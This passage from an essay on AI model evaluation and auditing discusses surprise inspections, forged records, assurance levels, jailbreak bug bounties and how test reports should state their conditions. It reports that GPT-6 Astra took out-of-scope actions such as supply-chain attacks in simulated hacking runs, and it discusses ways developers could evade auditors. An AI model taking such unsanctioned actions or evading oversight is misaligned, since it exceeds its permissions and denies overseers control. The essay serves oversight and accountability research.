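If the inspector gives a day's notice, the company can delete the copy before each visit, and the chance may fall to zero.

Surprise inspections work best for catching breaches that continue or recur. If an executive skipped an approval one afternoon in May, an inspector who arrives in June can find out only from records or people's memories. Repeating a model test wouldn't reveal the skipped approval either, because the result is equally likely with or without it.

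Repeated tests make some kinds of cheating harder. A developer that gives testers a safer model than it gives customers has to maintain that difference in every later comparison. But the prospect of a check deters only breaches that the check might reveal.

Unannounced checks can also test the company. An evaluator with permission could trigger a harmless security alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long staff take to pause the activity. This would be better evidence of whether OpenAI follows its 30-minute rule than any conversation with the model, and perhaps better than the alert log, which may omit alerts that failed to go off.

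### Forged records

The two-worlds comparison also applies to records, because records can be false. Minutes written during a meeting look the same as minutes that someone invented a month later, so a reviewer who has only the minutes must take them on trust.

The remedy is to compare sources that a forger would have to change together, such as calendars, messages, a document's edit history and separate interviews with the people who supposedly attended. If they all agree, the meeting probably took place, because faking them would require several people to tell the same lie, and any one of them could expose it. Records are therefore imperfect evidence about an approval, but testing the model usually provides no evidence about it.

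Companies can make forgery harder in advance. OpenAI's reinforcement learning guidelines recommend keeping transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage, which prevents later changes. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines don't cover models in internal or public use. Write-once storage can't stop someone from recording a false entry or leaving one out.

A developer could also send the institute a cryptographic fingerprint of its approval documents on the day of release. The institute would learn nothing about their contents, but in a later dispute the developer would have to produce documents that matched the fingerprint. A match would prove that the documents existed by that day, though not that they were accurate.

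Investigators may need access to the model as well as good records. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI, they could read what the agents had done, but they could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data or query the model involved to test explanations of the agents' behavior.

### Levels of assurance

How far a reviewer should go to rule out forgery depends on how much they trust the company. Brundage and colleagues built this into their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale of how much confidence an audit can justify.

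| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some documents, interviews with key staff | The tested system has no glaring fault | Undisclosed models, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; some model internals, decision records, interviews across departments | The company followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
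| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, staff and records of computing use | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception involving tampered monitoring or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to a restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

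An ordinary pre-release test covers roughly the technical half of AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale. The other half includes written statements from the company, a list of key staff and interviews about who is responsible for what. A government test without these offers less assurance about adherence than AAL-1, even if its technical work is excellent.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors could confirm from direct evidence that the right people approved a release. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a conclusion at this level, the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Auditors would need AAL-3 to be confident that a list of internal models is complete, because a sample of records can't rule out an unlisted model.

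The two lower levels are better at finding carelessness than fraud. This matters less if most breaches come from haste, but it makes these levels a poor choice for someone who suspects the company of lying.

The higher levels also cost more. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the levels above that. At $1 million each, ten AAL-2 audits would use all of CAISI's annual allocation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

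METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, since METR's staff can see internal systems and talk to the people who run them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Even if the arrangement achieves this, evaluators won't be able to answer questions that nobody inside the company can answer.

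### What full access cannot settle today

Some limits on testing are practical, and a longer window, the right checkpoint or permission to fine-tune would remove them. Model tests cannot show who approved a release, even in principle, because that information isn't in the model, but a reviewer can look for it in the company's records. Two other claims would remain unresolved even if a reviewer had the weights, the records and unlimited time with the staff.

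The first claim is that no method will ever bring out a particular ability. A model with the ability has different weights from one without it, so a tester with the weights has the information that would settle the claim but no way to interpret it. The AI Security Institute said that how far evaluations can elicit a system's full capabilities is an "open scientific question".

No number of failed attempts can establish the claim, because testers could always try another method. The institute therefore suggested retesting released systems when third parties develop new agent software or new ways to draw out capabilities.

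Taken literally, the claim is also false for almost any large model, because enough fine-tuning could teach the ability from scratch. It has to include limits on the attacker before anyone can sensibly test it. A developer could claim that five skilled people with $1 million, three months and the methods known in December 2026 could not get the model to complete a given task. Testers can act as that team, much as OpenAI's staff did when they tried to make gpt-oss dangerous. Their failure would be evidence for the narrower claim, but not proof. Researchers may one day be able to read a model's abilities from its weights, in which case the lack of proof would be a practical limit rather than one of principle.

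The second claim is that safeguards will hold against attacks nobody has invented yet. Anthropic's policy says the company expects its protections to meet its own recommended standard for some chemical and biological risks, but "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. If Anthropic's assessment is right, this is good evidence that it can find the kinds of attack those participants could find. But neither the participants nor the system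 can show what someone with a new idea will do in 2027.

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a search has missed, and it runs into the same problem. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of finds. If a bug bounty produces 40 successful attacks, and 10 of them are the only example of their type, the chance that the next success will be of a new type is about

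$$\frac{10}{40} = 25\%$$

This assumes the next attacker resembles the earlier ones, so it gives no estimate for an attacker with a much better model or a technique that did not exist during the bounty.

Even perfect knowledge of today's system would not tell us whether a safeguard will keep working, because that also depends on future events, including what attackers learn and how the developer responds.

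A developer's adherence seldom depends on whether its safeguards hold up after release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company has to make that judgement at a particular time. If someone breaks the safeguards in March, that doesn't show that the company breached its framework by releasing the model in January. A reviewer would ask what the company knew in January and whether its reasoning was sound.

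Developers could also make a promise that outsiders can check, such as repairing any universal jailbreak within seven days of a report. Testers who find one could then time the repair and attack the new version. OpenAI's reported one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent suggests that such a deadline is realistic for at least some faults.

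## Writing up a limited test

Most readers learn about a government test from a few sentences in the developer's system card. They can judge what the test showed about the model or how well the developer followed its framework only if those sentences include the test's limits. The testers know these limits by the time they finish and can usually describe them in a paragraph.

### What a report should state

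| What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Dates of the window, and staff time | Treating a few days of automated tests as a full assessment |
| Exact version, and what changed before release | Applying one checkpoint's score to another |
| Which safeguards were on, layer by layer | Reading a refusal as inability, or an unprotected result as something customers can get |
| Access, as a list of permitted operations | Assuming that testers looked for hidden abilities when they could only write prompts |
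| Token budget and other limits on each run | Blaming the model for failures that more tokens would have prevented |
| Number of tasks and runs | Mistaking luck for a difference between models, or a few failures for inability |
| Who supplied the scaffold and prompts | Counting the developer's method twice, as if two teams had agreed independently |
| Information taken on trust | Believing that the testers checked something only the developer vouched for |
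| Tests planned but dropped | Reading silence as a clean result |
| Developer's rights of review, and how it used them | Assuming that the testers were free to publish bad news |

Dates need staff time beside them. Two people have ten person-days in a working week, and twelve people have sixty.

People who repeat a result can easily leave out which version was tested. The headline *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* names the model but not the checkpoint, although the article distinguishes the two versions.

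Dropped tests need to be listed separately because outsiders can't tell what the testers had planned. UK AISI ran four tests of how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, but did not complete the tests in which Astra worked as an agent. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card. Without that disclosure, a reader could have assumed that UK AISI had completed the agent tests and found nothing.

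A right of review can allow a developer to correct factual errors, remove confidential details or block a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. A report should state which of these rights the developer had and what changed as a result.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. A test report could state, for example, that its findings no longer apply if the developer gives the model new tools.

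### Rewriting one sentence

In a system card, the sentence "Government partners tested the model before release" would be true whether a large team had spent a month with the finished model or one person had spent an afternoon with a prototype.

Suppose the institute in fact had one week with an early checkpoint and the classifiers off. A more useful version, with invented details, might read:

> Four staff from a government institute tested checkpoint 31 for cyber capabilities from 1 to 5 June. The version we released on 22 June had further training in tool use, and the institute did not test it. Our classifiers were off during the tests, but the model could still refuse requests. The testers could see its outputs and reasoning but could not fine-tune it. They used their own scaffold and gave the model four attempts at each of 30 tasks, with 10 million tokens per attempt. It solved nine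 tasks at least once, and its score was still rising at the token limit. The testers relied on our description of the tool formats used in training. They ran out of time for their planned biology tests. We reviewed their findings for confidential information and removed two task descriptions. The institute did not assess our decision to release the model.

| Claim | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|
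| The checkpoint could do nine of the tasks | Yes, if the testers checked the transcripts for cheating |
| The released model can do them too | Probably, because further training seldom removes an ability |
| The checkpoint could not do the other 21 | No. Four failures at a task are compatible with a success rate of up to 53% per attempt |
| The model is below the company's cyber threshold | Very weakly, because refusals, the token limit and later training could all hide or add ability |
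| The classifiers block attacks | No, because they were off |
| The model is safe to release as far as biology is concerned | No, because the testers dropped those tests |
| The company arranged a government test before release | Yes |

The claim in the last row may be enough for the company if its framework requires only some government testing. But a reader of the original sentence could easily have inferred several of the other claims.

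The longer version says that the model solved nine hacking tasks, which is the most important finding and was missing from the original. That is a reason to use the longer version even if a developer worries that so many qualifications make the test look feeble. A system card like Astra's, which has more than 70 figures, has room for it.

### What OpenAI and UK AISI published about Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers work by several outside testers, but gives different conditions for each of them.

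| | UK AISI | Apollo Research | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "Limited", with no figure | Three days | Not stated |
| Version | Not stated | Near-final | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Classifiers off for capability tests |
| Runs in the main test | 499, then 500 with clearer instructions | 10,000, plus 20,000 controls | Not stated |
| Tests not completed | Agent tests of monitoring | None mentioned | None mentioned |

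None of the three entries includes a token budget or describes OpenAI's right to review the findings. But OpenAI gave the length of Apollo's window and the versions SecureBio used, so it could presumably have given the same details for UK AISI unless the institute objected. The text also refers to UK AISI in the third person, so readers can't be sure whether the institute wrote it.

In the entry, OpenAI reports that Astra took out-of-scope actions, such as supply-chain attacks, in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of simulated hacking challenges. This fell to 2 of 500 after the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions. OpenAI also included the institute's caveats, among them that the tests covered only a small range of bad behaviour.

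On 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the card, UK AISI published its own post. The post's summary emphasised that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The card's UK AISI entry doesn't include this comparison. The card's opening overview omits the supply-chain finding and describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on OpenAI's own tests. Someone who read only the overview would get a very different impression from someone who read only the institute's summary.

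UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the comparison may be missing only because the institute did not yet have figures for the older models.

The percentages differ too. Help Net Security's account of the institute's findings put Astra's rate at 29.2%, more than twice the 12% in the card. Both figures could be right if the institute had added runs, changed the scenarios or counted attacks differently. A reader needs to know the conditions behind each figure to reconcile them.

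On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the card. The appendix's parts on alignment and monitoring contain only OpenAI's own tests, so readers can't tell from them whether UK AISI tested these models and kept the results private, or never received the models. This matters because OpenAI released both models around the time the White House asked for US testers to go first. OpenAI could have settled this with one sentence naming the institutes that had access.

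OpenAI's card sets a good example for handling corrections. It lists each change with its date, including new values for a health test that OpenAI had run with the wrong configuration. Institutes could do the same when they revise a score, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5's result on a simulated attack.

OpenAI and UK AISI also published accounts of the July cyber runs. The two accounts agree on the main test conditions, but OpenAI attributes the events that didn't involve its own model to "another lab", which UK AISI identifies as Anthropic.

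News reports can state a test's conditions along with its results. Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, reported that UK AISI's cyber results for GPT-5.5 came from a controlled research environment and did not directly describe the public version.

### How much stays unpublished

From January to 26 October 2026, UK AISI's blog listed three posts that each reported a test of one closed model: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The first two are about hacking ability and the third is about unsanctioned attacks. None is about a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

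This count understates what the institute has made public, because some of its results appear elsewhere. For example, its findings on how easily people can monitor Astra are in OpenAI's system card but don't seem to have their own post. Outsiders also can't work out what share of the institute's work remains unpublished, since there seems to be no complete public list of the models it has tested.

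Even less is public about CAISI's work. NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by May but did not list them all, and the center has since stopped publishing its research, according to AP. In July, however, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They found it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Institutes can download an open-weight model without the developer's permission, which probably makes the results easier to publish.

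The usual reasons for withholding results are security and confidentiality. OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because some systems may still lack a fix. It published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, because the full version could help attackers. It shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outside experts. Institutes handle similar material. UK AISI left its biological results out of the joint report on o1, and CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified settings.

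Developers' terms impose other restrictions. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The terms disclosed by private evaluators vary widely. OpenAI could block METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol if they relied on non-public information, whereas Anthropic can require only narrow redactions from METR's staff inside the company.

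The full terms under which the government institutes test models do not seem to be public. If an institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, chose to keep the result private or lacked permission to publish.

### Existing templates

Testers can start from the three-page template provided with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which proposes a reporting standard for question-based tests of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to develop the standard.

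The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how they brought out the model's ability, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a typical test needs 22 or 23 of them.

Several criteria match the checklist above, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the number of runs, and others would improve the checklist. A report should state which results would have shown the conclusion was wrong, and whether the testers registered them in advance. It should also describe notable disagreements over what the results mean, and how long people had to interpret them before release. For example, readers of an agreed conclusion would want to know if UK AISI's experts had disagreed about whether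 a score was worrying.

The standard's summary checklist has no item for the length of the testing window, dropped tests or the developer's right to review the text. These omissions are understandable because McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for developers reporting on benchmarks. They also point to "Audit Cards", a separate proposal for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, including limits on computing and data and whether anyone independent reviewed it. A government institute could combine the standard with Audit Cards.

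Outsiders can use such a standard to grade reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three developers' reports from spring 2025 against it, and argues that more detailed public reporting would let more experts suggest better methods. But a complete report can still describe a bad test because, as McCaslin and colleagues stress, their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation.

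### The case against publishing everything

Some details would help attackers. A transcript of a successful jailbreak is a set of instructions, and criminals can use even a high score to choose which model to try. Publishing the test questions also spoils them for testing later models.

When testing is voluntary, a developer that expects an institute to publish every embarrassing result may offer less access next time, or none. An institute that keeps some findings private may therefore learn more and get more problems fixed. Brundage and colleagues add that many important details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them, so publishing raw material would not by itself give the public well-founded trust.

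These are good reasons to withhold some results and methods, but they rarely apply to the conditions of a test. Knowing that testers had five days, used checkpoint 31 and gave each attempt 10 million tokens would be almost no help to an attacker, but it helps readers a lot because these conditions limit what any result could have shown.

A workable compromise is to publish the conditions of every test that a developer cites, even if the results stay private. The public statement about a confidential biology test might give the dates, the model version, the safeguard setting, the kinds of test and the developer's rights of review, followed by "The results are confidential." If the safeguard classifiers were off throughout, a reader would know that the developer can't use the test as evidence that the classifiers work.

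The institute and the developer should agree on this statement before testing starts and publish it whatever the outcome. If they published the conditions only after reassuring results, people would soon treat a missing statement as bad news, so withholding it wouldn't hide the results. When testing ends, they can add the dropped tests and any changes to the plan. If naming a dropped test would reveal a weakness, they can give its general subject instead.

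Someone else should still see the withheld results. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in their report. An institute can't independently check a test it ran itself, but another country's institute or a security-cleared reviewer could read the full results and state whether the public summary fairly reflects them.

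This compromise can't cover a classified test whose conditions, or even existence, are secret. The government may still learn something useful from such a test, but the developer should not cite it publicly as evidence that a model is safe, because outsiders couldn't judge what it showed.
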